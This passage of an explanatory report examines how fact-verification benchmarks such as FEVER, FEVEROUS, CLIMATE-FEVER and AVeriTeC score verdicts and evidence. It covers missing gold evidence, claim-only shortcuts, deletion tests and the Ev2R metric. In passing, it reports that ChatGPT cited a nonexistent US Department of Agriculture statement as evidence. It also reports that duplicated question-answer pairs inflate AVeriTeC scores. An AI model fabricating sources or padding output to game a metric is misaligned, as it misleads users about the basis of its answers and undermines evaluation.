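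Placeholder text causes a more extreme version of the problem. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports a test of a simple word-frequency classifier on a subset of FEVER. After training on NEI claims paired with a placeholder, the classifier scored 1.000 on NEI claims paired with the placeholder and 0.000 on NEI claims paired with real sentences that resembled the claim but did not settle it.

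### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The first baselines, now mainly of historical interest, scored 31.87% on FEVER and 18% on FEVEROUS. The FEVEROUS baseline scored 12% when limited to sentences and 5% when limited to tables.

UNC-NLP won the 2018 competition with a FEVER score of 64.21%, more than double the baseline's score on the same claims. Bust a move! won in 2021 with a FEVEROUS score of 27%. Papelo came second that year with 26%. It gave more correct verdicts than Bust a move! (58% against 56%) but found complete evidence less often (35% against 43%).

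Across the entries to the 2021 competition, the correlation between FEVEROUS score and evidence recall was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for FEVER score in 2018. The correlation between score and verdict accuracy was 0.92 in both years. In their report on the 2021 competition, Aly and colleagues attribute the difference to FEVER's NEI rule, which lets systems win a third of the points without any evidence.

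Later systems improved on the winners. On FEVER, a 2023 system called BEVERS reached 80.24% verdict accuracy and 94.41% evidence recall, according to *CFEVER* (2024), which introduces a Chinese dataset modelled on FEVER. On FEVEROUS, a system called UnifEE scored 41.50% in 2023. Wu and colleagues scored 44.75% later that year, which appears to be the highest published score on the test set.

| Benchmark and system | Correct verdict | Complete evidence | Joint score |
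|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: baseline in the 2018 competition | 48.84% | 47.87% | 27.45% |
| FEVER: UNC-NLP, 2018 | 68.21% | 70.91% | 64.21% |
| FEVEROUS: baseline in the 2021 competition | 46% | 29% | 18% |
| FEVEROUS: Bust a move!, 2021 | 56% | 43% | 27% |
| FEVEROUS: UnifEE, 2023 | 65.04% | 53.87% | 41.50% |
| FEVEROUS: Wu and colleagues, 2023 | 65.16% | 60.01% | 44.75% |

*All figures are for test sets. For FEVER, the evidence column covers only Supported and Refuted claims.*

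Official scores from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. One likely reason is that the FEVER workshop's competition has moved to AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that uses a different score. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winning entry to the 2025 competition.

Chen and Li report joint scores from 2026 for two 8-billion-parameter language models that they did not train for the task. The better one, Qwen3-8B, scored 48.55% on 2,000 FEVER development claims and 33.56% on 2,000 FEVEROUS claims. They also trained smaller classifiers, which scored 42.02% on the FEVEROUS development set using evidence from UnifEE. These results are below the best earlier ones, but Chen and Li were studying how the scores behave and used small models with simple retrieval, so their results give little indication of what the strongest models of 2026 could achieve.

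Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher number in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reached 95.66% verdict accuracy on FEVER and 94.28% "strict" accuracy, which also takes evidence into account. However, they gave the model the relevant documents, left out NEI claims and required only one gold sentence. Under their rule, {a, d, e, f, g} in the earlier example would earn the point. The 94.28% is therefore not a FEVER score, but it shows that even a small model can now judge these claims very accurately when it doesn't have to search for the source.

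### What a change in the score means

A joint score can rise because a system judges claims better or because it submits better evidence. Chen and Li separated the two by saving a system's verdicts and evidence, then scoring them in new combinations. They gave four trained classifiers evidence from UnifEE and from an older system called DCUF. The average FEVEROUS scores were:

| Evidence used to reach the verdict | Scored with DCUF evidence | Scored with UnifEE evidence |
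|---|---|---|
| DCUF | 32.41% | 40.33% |
| UnifEE | 32.94% | 42.02% |

Switching from DCUF to UnifEE raised the score by 9.61 percentage points, from 32.41% to 42.02%, but verdict accuracy improved by only 1.96 points. Keeping DCUF's verdicts and changing only the submitted evidence raised the score by 7.92 points. Most of the gain therefore came from submitting more complete evidence for verdicts that were already correct. A joint score is partly meant to reward this, but a reader who saw only the rise in the score might assume that the classifiers had become much better at judging claims.

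The joint score depends on how often a system gets both the right verdict and complete evidence for the same claim, so verdict accuracy and evidence coverage alone do not determine it. With UnifEE evidence, the classifiers gave the right verdict on 70.05% of claims and had complete evidence for 55.07%. The joint score was 42%, but it would have been about 39% if the two were independent. The classifiers were therefore right on about 62% of the claims for which they had incomplete evidence. Some of these verdicts were presumably lucky guesses, since the classifiers chose only between Supported and Refuted.

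A score of zero is just as hard to interpret. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* traces the gold evidence through a fact-checking system to find where the system fails. In one test, on 293 claims from FEVER, its sequel FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, the system searched small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. It wrongly answered NEI for 34 Supported or Refuted claims, and for 33 of these it had retrieved complete gold evidence. In 15 of those 33 cases, the language model chose NEI. In the other 18, it chose Supported or Refuted, but automatic checks on its answer changed the verdict to NEI. Better retrieval would not have corrected any of the 33 errors, yet they would get the same joint score as a failure to find any evidence.

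A correct answer with complete evidence also does not prove that the system relied on that evidence. Deng and colleagues tested this by asking models for a verdict and supporting sentences, deleting those sentences from the document and asking again. After one deletion, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 56% of its original accuracy on FEVER, and GPT-4o-mini kept 45%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models were drawing on facts memorised in training. Memorisation is probably part of the explanation, but a document may also contain other sentences that justify the same verdict.

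### Evidence that the annotators missed

The FEVER and FEVEROUS scorers compare the identifiers of a system's evidence, such as page title and sentence number, with those in the gold sets. They give no credit for another sentence with the same information unless an annotator recorded it too. The scores are therefore reliable only if the gold sets cover all the ways to justify a verdict.

FEVER's regular annotators recorded only 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found. A system needs to return only one recorded set to earn the point, so the share of good answers that lose it may be smaller than the share of evidence that is missing. Many of the missing sentences were also interchangeable. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly film credits. A system would lose the point only if it returned unrecorded credits and none of the sentences that the regular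 annotator had chosen.

Thorne and colleagues also examined 961 test claims for which their baseline received no credit. In 210 cases (21.85%), it had retrieved valid evidence that no annotator had recorded. In 274 cases (28.51%), its verdict was correct but it had not met the evidence requirement. They do not say how many claims were in both groups, so the effect on the score is uncertain. If the sample was representative and the baseline's verdict was correct in all 210 cases, counting that evidence would have raised its score from 31.87% to about 47%. The true increase is probably much smaller, because the baseline will have given the wrong verdict in some of those cases.

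After the 2018 competition, volunteers checked some of the evidence that the teams had submitted. By the time the organisers wrote their report, the volunteers had checked 618 claims and found 308 new evidence sets for Supported and Refuted claims, as well as 87 NEI claims that should have been Supported or Refuted. On those 87 claims, a system received the point if it answered NEI without searching and lost it if it found the decisive sentence and gave the right verdict. The organisers had mostly selected claims for checking that many systems got wrong, so errors are probably less common in the test set as a whole. They planned to add the new evidence to the test set, which would correct only the errors that the volunteers had found.

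A gold set in FEVEROUS can also contain too much evidence. When two annotators worked on the same claim, one annotator's evidence was a proper subset of the other's in 27% of cases. Aly and colleagues suggest that some annotators had combined repeated information in one set when it belonged in two. If a and c each prove a claim but the dataset records them as the single set {a, c}, a system that returns only a scores zero, even though a is enough to justify its verdict. This further favours systems that return as many pieces of evidence as the limit allows.

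Checking submitted evidence by hand, as the volunteers did, would be fairer, and Thorne and colleagues recommended it for more reliable evaluation. But it is slow, and each new system can return sentences that no one has checked. This problem is larger for datasets that take evidence from the open web, and these datasets use approximate matching instead.

### The unit of credit

FEVER and FEVEROUS check evidence down to individual sentences and table cells, but they give credit only for a whole claim. For the claim about the film *Red Sundown*, two gold cells support the part about the film's credits, and a gold sentence supports the part about the author's pen names. A system that returns both cells but misses the sentence scores zero, the same as if it had returned nothing.

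Researchers can measure partial success by the share of gold items a system finds. On the FEVEROUS development set, Wu and colleagues' system found 75.50% of gold sentences and 77.16% of gold cells, although it had complete sets for only 61.43% of claims. But each item of evidence does not necessarily match one part of a claim. To verify that a country won the most gold medals, annotators had to select the medal count of every country in the table. If the claim also says that the country hosted the games, the gold evidence might be 20 cells for the medals and one sentence for the host. A system that missed the sentence would find 95% of the items but verify only half of the claim. A scorer could detect this only if the dataset recorded which evidence belonged to which part, and neither FEVER nor FEVEROUS does.

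## What a single verdict leaves out

The FEVEROUS claim about the film *Red Sundown* is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay, based on a story by Lewis B. Patten, and that Patten often published as Lewis Ford, Lee Leighton and Joseph Wayne. A reader can split this into five parts and match each to the evidence that Aly and colleagues print with the claim. The verdict is Supported, which requires evidence for everything in the claim, so all five parts must be Supported.

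A variant of the claim, constructed for this report, names the film's director, Jack Arnold, as its screenwriter. The verdict would be Refuted, and the cell naming Berkeley would be enough evidence, because for a refuted claim, annotators record only the evidence that contradicts it.

| Part of the claim | Original claim | Constructed variant |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the screenplay | Supported by a table cell | Refuted by the same cell |
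| Patten wrote the story | Supported by a second cell | No label or evidence |
| Patten published as Lewis Ford | Supported by a sentence | No label or evidence |
| Patten published as Lee Leighton | Supported by the same sentence | No label or evidence |
| Patten published as Joseph Wayne | Supported by the same sentence | No label or evidence |

### Labels that nobody can recover

The last four parts of the variant are still true, but its dataset entry would contain nothing about them. If the claim also included a made-up pen name, the entry could be the same. An annotator who spots the wrong screenwriter first has no reason to look up Patten.

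A reader can tell from the cell that the screenwriter is wrong, but someone would have to search Wikipedia again to label the other four parts. The same problem affects any Refuted claim in FEVEROUS that has several parts.

FEVEROUS is hard to turn into a dataset of sub-claims because it gives each claim a single verdict. If someone split the claims, a program could label every part of a Supported claim as Supported. But a classifier also needs examples of false parts, and those occur in Refuted claims, where the dataset doesn't label the parts.

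A single verdict can also earn a system full credit for wrong reasoning. Suppose a system accepts Jack Arnold as the screenwriter but wrongly concludes that Patten never used the name Joseph Wayne, and so answers Refuted. If the cell naming Berkeley is among the cells it returns (up to 25), it earns the full FEVEROUS point, even though it accepted the only false part of the claim and rejected a true one.

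### Counting the patterns

Each of the five parts could be Supported, Refuted or NEI, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns of labels. If one refuted part is enough to refute the claim, these patterns collapse into three verdicts:

- *Supported* requires all five parts to be Supported, so only 1 pattern gives this verdict.
- *NEI* requires that no part is Refuted and at least one is NEI. There are 2⁵ = 32 patterns without a Refuted part, and one of them is the Supported pattern, which leaves 31.
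- *Refuted* covers the remaining 211 patterns.

For a claim with n parts, the numbers are 1, 2ⁿ − 1 and 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ:

| Parts | All patterns | Supported | NEI | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 | 243 | 1 | 31 | 211 |

These counts overstate the loss in practice, because the patterns are not equally likely. One sentence lists all three of Patten's pen names, so those parts will usually have the same label. A mutation that swaps one name typically makes only one part false. But even if exactly one of the five parts is wrong and the rest are right, a Refuted verdict still leaves five possibilities.

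Chen, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *LOREN*, tried to recover the missing labels without asking anyone to annotate them. Their system splits a FEVER claim into phrases and estimates how likely each phrase is to be Supported, Refuted or NEI. It learns from verdicts on whole claims, using a probabilistic version of the same rule:

P(claim Supported) = P(phrase 1 Supported) × … × P(phrase n Supported)

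P(claim Refuted) = 1 − (1 − P(phrase 1 Refuted)) × … × (1 − P(phrase n Refuted))

The "not enough info" (NEI) verdict gets the remaining probability. Given the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, the system should pick out "won" as the faulty phrase. Chen and colleagues report over 96% agreement between the phrase labels and the final verdict. This shows that the labels are consistent with the verdict, but for a refuted claim with five phrases, 211 different patterns of phrase labels would be consistent with it. Someone has to label phrases by hand to check whether the system picks out the right phrase.

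The rule also works only for claims whose parts are joined by "and". The system in *TRUST Agents* (2026) therefore writes a logical formula for each claim before combining the labels. If a claim said that Berkeley *or* Arnold wrote the screenplay, one supported part would be enough to support it. A "not" reverses a part's label, and "if A, then B" becomes "not A, or B". When the system cannot parse the formula, it takes a majority vote over the parts' labels. A majority vote would accept the *Red Sundown* variant, because four of its five parts are correct.

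### Right verdicts without evidence

A system can also reach the right verdict without checking any part of a claim. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on FEVER claims and verdicts but gave it no evidence. It gave the right verdict on 61.7% of development claims, far more than guessing would and only about 8 percentage points below the classifier from UNC-NLP's winning system, which did see evidence.

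The strongest clues were negative phrases, which annotators had used to make claims false. In the training data, Refuted claims contained 83% of the uses of "did not", 87% of those of "refused to" and 90% of those of "yet to". Highlighting the word "not" in the annotation interface did not prevent such clues, and phrases without it, such as "yet to", predict the verdict just as reliably.

Knowledge of the world seems to have helped less than patterns in the claims themselves. Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones. The classifier reached 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones.

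Other datasets have the same problem. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) compares classifiers that see only the claim with classifiers that also see a second text. On FEVER without its NEI claims, accuracy was 79.09% with the claim alone and 92.24% with evidence. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two datasets of real-world claims, the claim-only classifier did better.

FEVEROUS largely removed the clues in the wording, so a classifier that saw only the claim scored just 2 percentage points higher than always answering Supported. But large language models may already know the answer. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five models on 4,000 FEVEROUS claims, half Supported and half Refuted. The models were right 61% to 64% of the time without evidence, and 76% to 82% with the gold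 evidence. They had no training on FEVEROUS verdicts for this test, so they probably did better than guessing without evidence mostly because they remembered facts.

The same models scored 72% to 83% without evidence on CLIMATE-FEVER, a dataset of claims about climate change. Always choosing the more common of the two labels would score about 72%, so the models beat that baseline by at most about 11 percentage points.

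### Changing the evidence

To rule out shortcuts based on wording, Schuster and colleagues built a test set known as Symmetric FEVER. They took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and second evidence that state a contrary fact. Crossing the two pairs produces four cases:

| | Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence calls Roth an English actor and director | Supported | Refuted |
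| Evidence calls Roth an American actor and director | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim is Supported once and Refuted once. A program that ignores the evidence must give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half the cases right. Because Roth really is English, the invented evidence also shows whether a model follows the text it is given or its own knowledge.

The set contains 956 cases, built from 239 that UNC-NLP's classifier had labelled correctly. Three classifiers that scored 81% to 86% on ordinary FEVER claims scored 56% to 59% on the new cases. Giving more weight to training claims in which a phrase appeared with a different verdict than usual raised one classifier's score from 58.3% to 61.6%, but lowered its score on ordinary claims from 86.2% to 84.6%. Other methods listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) scored between 57% and 66%, so correcting the training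 process solved only part of the problem.

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found a larger number of such cases in Wikipedia's edit history. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and identified 107,056 edits that changed a fact. Where possible, they wrote two claims for each edit, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, also includes invented edits to FEVER evidence and has 488,904 pairs of claims and evidence in total.

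A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases when researchers replaced the evidence with a contrasting version. After they added the VitaminC dataset to its training, that rose to 86%, while its accuracy on FEVER fell by less than one point. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) also uses VitaminC, taking 5,227 pairs of test cases in which the claim stays the same and a change to a number in the evidence reverses the verdict.

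Changing the evidence shows whether a classifier uses it, but not whether the classifier checks the whole claim. One VitaminC claim states that the Prius sold less than 5 million units and accounted for over 65.5% of Toyota's worldwide sales. The old Wikipedia sentence gives 4.7 million and 66.8%, and the new one gives 5.264 million and 65.4%. Both parts of the claim change from true to false, so a classifier that checks only the number of units gets the right verdict with either sentence.

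### Removing the evidence

Deng and colleagues ran their deletion test for four rounds. In each round, they removed the sentences a model had cited and had it judge the claim again. Once the document no longer justifies a verdict, the right answer is "not enough information" (NEI).

If a₀ is a model's accuracy before any deletion and aᵣ is the share of claims for which it still gives the original correct verdict after round r, the proportion of accuracy lost is 1 − aᵣ/a₀. A high loss is therefore good. The results on FEVER, without its NEI claims, were:

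| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Loss after one round | Loss after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91% | 78.21% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15% | 98.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.19% | 66.95% | 95.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.08% | 43.79% | 67.85% |
| Llama with standard fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75% | 11.02% |
| Llama trained on deletions | 95.66% | 99.06% | 99.99% |

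A model may keep some accuracy after the first round because other sentences in the document justify the same verdict. If so, its accuracy should keep falling as later rounds remove those sentences. Gemini and Qwen fit this pattern, with almost no accuracy left after four rounds. The fine-tuned Llama, which had the highest accuracy of all, did not fit it, because it lost about 11% in the first round and almost nothing afterwards.

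The fine-tuned model's behaviour probably also has a simpler cause than memorised facts. Its training examples all had sufficient evidence and a verdict of Supported or Refuted, so they did little to teach it when to answer NEI.

The last model in the table was trained on each claim twice, once with the full document and the correct verdict, and once without the gold evidence and with NEI as the correct answer. Since gold evidence is often incomplete, the researchers also used three other language models to find further valid sentences, and added those that a majority chose. The near-perfect result is less surprising given that the model was trained to do what the test measures. But the behaviour carried over to three datasets that the model had not trained on, where it lost at least 92% of its accuracy after one round of deletion. On CLIMATE-FEVER, however, the training left its accuracy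 before deletion at 74.86%, compared with 84.45% after standard fine-tuning.

A version of this test could examine each part of a claim separately. Deleting only the sentence about Patten's pen names should change the verdict on the original *Red Sundown* claim from Supported to NEI, but it should not change the verdict on the variant with the wrong screenwriter. Deng and colleagues delete everything the model cites at once, so their results do not distinguish a model that checked every part from one that checked only one.

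### When the evidence disagrees

In FEVER and FEVEROUS, all the gold evidence for a claim leads to the same verdict. Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *CLIMATE-FEVER*, allowed for disagreement. They collected 1,535 climate claims from the internet and used software to find five Wikipedia sentences for each. Two or more annotators then labelled every sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. The majority decided each sentence's label, with ties counting as NEI, and a rule turned the five labels into one for the claim:

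- *Supported* (655 claims): at least one sentence supports the claim and none refutes it.
- *Refuted* (253 claims): at least one sentence refutes the claim and none supports it.
- *Disputed* (153 claims): at least one sentence supports the claim and at least one refutes it.
- *NEI* (474 claims): all five sentences are NEI.

One claim labelled Disputed is that an article in *Science* showed carbon dioxide rising 200 to 1,000 years after temperatures. Of the five evidence sentences, one about Antarctic ice cores supports the claim, since carbon dioxide sometimes lagged behind temperature in the distant past. Another refutes it, because carbon dioxide levels follow recent warming by only five months. The two sentences may both be true, since they concern different periods. None of the five confirms a separate part of the claim, that *Science* published such an article. The label Disputed does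 not show whether sources conflict, the claim is vague, or part of it is unverified.

Labelling each evidence sentence is different from labelling each part of a claim. One claim states that the Greenland ice sheet is already a major contributor to rising sea levels, that losing it entirely would raise the oceans by six metres, and that this would flood many of the world's largest cities. All five evidence sentences give the total rise as around seven metres. The annotator accepted this as close enough and marked all five as supporting the claim, so its verdict is Supported, although no sentence covers the ice sheet's present contribution or the flooded cities.

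Under FEVEROUS's rule, the parts without evidence would make the whole claim NEI. In CLIMATE-FEVER, a single supporting sentence makes the claim Supported even if the other four are NEI. Diggelmann and colleagues recognise that evidence often covers only some aspects of a claim, and they doubt that a final verdict is possible. They say they derived one only to measure how well a system trained on FEVER would do on their claims. Excluding Disputed claims, the system labelled 38.78% correctly, compared with about 78% on FEVER.

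Separate labels for the evidence can also expose mistakes in a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes a test in which ten language models read the same passages, assessed each one and then gave a verdict. In 27 cases, a model answered Supported or Refuted although every passage it had assessed with confidence pointed to the opposite verdict. In 19 of these, the annotators had chosen that opposite verdict, so the model had judged the evidence correctly but given the wrong answer.

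### The case for one verdict

A single verdict leaves nothing out when a claim has only one part, as the first row of the table of patterns shows. Most FEVER claims are close to single-part claims, so sub-claim labels would add little.

People who consult a fact-checking system often want one answer. Aly and colleagues expected developers to use FEVEROUS for systems that assign overall labels like those on journalists' fact-checking websites. Someone deciding whether to share the *Red Sundown* variant may only need to know that it contains an error, but an editor correcting it needs to know which name to change.

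Some parts of a claim can also affect its verdict more than others. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) breaks claims into yes-or-no questions and predicts a rating from the share answered "yes". On average, the prediction is only one step away from the correct rating, such as "mostly true" instead of "true". But in one example, two of the four answers were "yes", so the predicted rating was "half-true". The correct rating was "barely-true" because some questions mattered more than others. By this measure, the *Red Sundown* variant would score 0.8 out of 1.

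A claim can mislead even if all its parts are true. Aly and colleagues note that FEVEROUS does not cover cherry-picking, where someone takes true facts out of context to create a false impression. Checking each fact separately would not reveal the problem, so someone still has to judge the claim as a whole.

Chen and colleagues considered it unrealistic to label phrases by hand because of the labour involved. At the FEVEROUS annotators' average pace, one pass through the dataset takes about 4,000 hours. Sub-claim labels would have added to that time, especially for Refuted claims, where annotators could no longer stop at the first contradiction.

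Finer labels also give annotators more opportunities to disagree. If two annotators had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each of five parts, they would agree on all five only 59% of the time. They might still agree on the verdict, since two people who disagree about a pen name can both see that the claim has the wrong screenwriter. In CLIMATE-FEVER, where annotators labelled each evidence sentence, agreement was 0.334 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for FEVEROUS verdicts was 0.65, but the two figures are not directly comparable, and real claims about climate change are harder to judge than claims written from Wikipedia.

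Much of the extra work would be on Refuted and NEI claims, for which annotators would have to search further. FEVEROUS has about 38,000 of these, or 44% of the dataset. Every part of a Supported claim is already known to be Supported, and annotators have already found the evidence, so they would only need to record which evidence belongs to which part.

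## Scoring evidence found on the open web

FEVER and FEVEROUS can compare evidence by its identifiers because every system searches the same copy of Wikipedia. This doesn't work when evidence may come from any web page. The same fact appears on many pages, so a system that found an official statistic in a newspaper would get no credit if the annotator had found it on a government site. Different facts can also settle the same claim.

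Two annotators for *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of real-world claims, separately checked a claim involving alcohol consumption in South Africa. One recorded that the country ranked ninth out of 53 African countries in 2016, and the other that average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Both facts can help establish how South Africa compares with other countries, but neither follows from the other.

*Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Dr Fauci, in a recent press statement, had advised against wearing masks outdoors. A fact-checker could refute it by showing that someone else made the statement or that the statement said something different. If the reference evidence contains only one of these refutations, the scorer needs a way to handle the other. The first scorer for AVeriTeC compared the wording of the retrieved evidence with that of the reference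 evidence. Its replacement, Ev2R, compares the facts in them.

### Questions and answers as evidence

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos built AVeriTeC from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. It contains 4,568 claims, and up to five annotators worked on each one. No annotator saw the same claim twice.

The first annotator extracted the main claim from an article and added any missing context, such as who "we" refers to in "we have 21 million unemployed". The team then removed predictions, opinions and claims that depended on images or video.

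A second annotator turned the journalist's reasoning into questions and answers and also chose a verdict. Each answer had to come from a web page other than the journalist's article. The annotators' search tool returned only pages published before the claim, because a system checking a new claim would have no later reports to consult. Claims have 2.6 questions on average. Annotators copied 53% of the answers from the source, wrote 26% in their own words and gave 17% as yes or no. For the other 4%, they found no answer.

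A third annotator saw only the claim and the question-answer pairs, and reached a verdict from them. If it matched the second annotator's verdict, the team considered the evidence sufficient. If not, two new annotators repeated both steps, and the team discarded the claim if those two also disagreed. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset needed this second round.

This check guards against a common fault in datasets of real claims, where the verdict comes from a journalist but the recorded evidence does not justify it. It probably also makes the dataset easier than a fact-checker's usual work, since it removes claims that people could not agree on. Even so, when new annotators researched 100 claims from the dataset again, their verdicts agreed with the originals at a Fleiss kappa of only 0.503, or 0.619 on a version of kappa better suited to unbalanced labels.

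AVeriTeC adds a fourth verdict, Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking, to the usual three. It covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. One such claim, for which FEVEROUS would have no suitable label, is that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

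The date restriction was only approximate, because Google sometimes misdated pages and annotators who could not date a claim used the date of the fact-checking article instead. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos estimate that about 6% of answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had already covered the claim.

### Matching by wording

The first AVeriTeC scorer, Hungarian METEOR, compares a system's question-answer pairs with the gold pairs. It scores their similarity with METEOR, a machine translation metric based mainly on shared words. The Hungarian algorithm then matches the pairs to maximize total similarity, using each pair at most once.

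Let Y be the gold pairs and Ŷ the system's pairs. Let f(ŷ, y) be the METEOR similarity of two pairs, and let X(ŷ, y) be 1 if the algorithm matches them and 0 if it does not. The evidence score is:

u(Ŷ, Y) = (1 / |Y|) × max Σ Σ f(ŷ, y) X(ŷ, y)

The sums run over all combinations of a system pair and a gold pair, and the maximum is over all possible matchings. In words, the score is the total similarity of the best matching divided by the number of gold pairs. Suppose a system submits two pairs, A and B, for a claim with two gold pairs:

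| | Gold pair 1 | Gold pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System pair A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| System pair B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Matching A with 1 and B with 2 gives a total of 0.6. Matching A with 2 and B with 1 gives 0.7, so the algorithm uses this matching and the evidence score is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. A system earns a point for a claim if its evidence score is at least 0.25 and its verdict is correct. The AVeriTeC score is the share of claims for which the system earns a point.

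If f were 1 for identical evidence and 0 otherwise, the formula would give the share of gold evidence that the system found, so it generalises the exact matching used for FEVER. Like FEVER's scoring, it does not penalise irrelevant evidence, although it counts only the first ten pairs.

The formula also rewards repetition. If the system in the example submitted A twice, the two copies could match both gold pairs and the score would rise to 0.45. Several teams noticed this in the first competition based on the dataset. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, confirmed it by adding two copies of every question to their baseline's output. The baseline's evidence score rose by 2 points and its AVeriTeC score by 0.5.

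A more serious problem is that good evidence often scores badly. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos compared the two sets of human annotations for the same 100 claims and found an average score of 0.22, so one annotator's evidence would often fail the threshold if the other's were the gold evidence. Their baseline system scored almost the same on the test set, 0.21, but its low scores were much more often due to wrong evidence.

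The threshold of 0.25 was chosen after looking at examples, and results depend heavily on it. Lowering it to 0.20 would have raised the baseline's AVeriTeC score from 15% to 23%.

The score can also be a poor measure of the evidence's quality. In one case from the 2024 competition, a system's evidence contradicted the gold evidence by giving different numbers, but it scored high because the wording was similar. In another, human raters gave the evidence full marks in every category, but it scored poorly because its length and wording differed from the gold answer.

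The scorer also does not check whether an answer matches its source. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos asked ChatGPT, which had no search engine, about a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT gave the correct verdict, Supported, but cited a nonexistent statement from the US Department of Agriculture as evidence.

To see whether competitors' systems did this, Schlichtkrull and colleagues read 20 answers from each of the top four, all of which an automatic check had failed to confirm. The sources supported all 20 of the winner's answers, but only 12 of the fourth-place system's. The errors were typically misreadings, such as quoting a passage out of context, and the organisers found no invented evidence.

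### Comparing facts instead of words

Ev2R compares what the evidence states instead of how it is worded. A language model splits the gold evidence and the system's evidence into atomic facts. It then decides which facts in each text the other one supports, using no outside knowledge. This gives two measures:

precision = facts in the system's evidence that the gold evidence supports / all facts in the system's evidence

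recall = facts in the gold evidence that the system's evidence supports / all facts in the gold evidence

The scorer also has a second component, for evidence that is valid but different from the gold evidence. A classifier reads the claim and the system's evidence and gives a probability for each verdict. Ev2R takes the probability of the correct verdict as a confidence score between 0 and 1. The final score gives equal weight to both components:

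Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × confidence

Suppose the gold evidence contains four facts and the system's evidence supports three of them, so recall is 0.75. The system's evidence contains ten facts, and the gold evidence supports four of them, so precision is 0.40. F1 is then 2 × 0.40 × 0.75 / (0.40 + 0.75) = 0.52. If the classifier's confidence in the correct verdict is 0.90, the final score is 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.71.

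An example from Akhtar and colleagues shows why the confidence score is useful. A claim states that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by people living abroad. The gold evidence ranks it seventh, while a system found a source that ranks it sixth. Both sources refute the claim, but their facts do not match. The classifier can still predict Refuted from the system's evidence.

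Comparing facts does not always reveal an error. One system's evidence on Scottish health spending closely resembled the gold evidence, but it supported the claim and the gold evidence did not, so the confidence score was low.

Each component can still mislead. Evidence that shares no facts with the gold set has an F1 of zero, so it scores at most 0.5 even if it settles the claim. The classifier may be confident for the wrong reason, because Akhtar and colleagues trained it partly on FEVER, where a classifier can often predict the verdict from the claim alone. If it recognised a false claim by its wording, irrelevant evidence could also score close to 0.5.

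### The test against human ratings

Akhtar and colleagues tested Ev2R on evidence that systems had submitted to the 2024 competition. Thirteen teams rated samples of one another's evidence. Each team's batch included five samples with known answers, and the researchers kept only the batches in which the team had answered these correctly. This left 278 ratings.

The raters chose the verdict that each piece of evidence justified, which showed whether it led to the same verdict as the gold evidence. They also rated how much of the gold evidence it covered and how relevant it was to the claim. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each scorer's results and these ratings. A value of 1 means the scorer and the raters ranked the evidence in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

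| Scorer | Same verdict | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| METEOR without the matching step | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ev2R with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Ev2R with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Ev2R with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Ev2R's classifier alone | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

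Hungarian METEOR was no better than random numbers at identifying evidence that led to the right verdict. The best version of Ev2R reached a correlation of 0.50, which is a large improvement but accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings (0.50² = 0.25). With 278 ratings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6.

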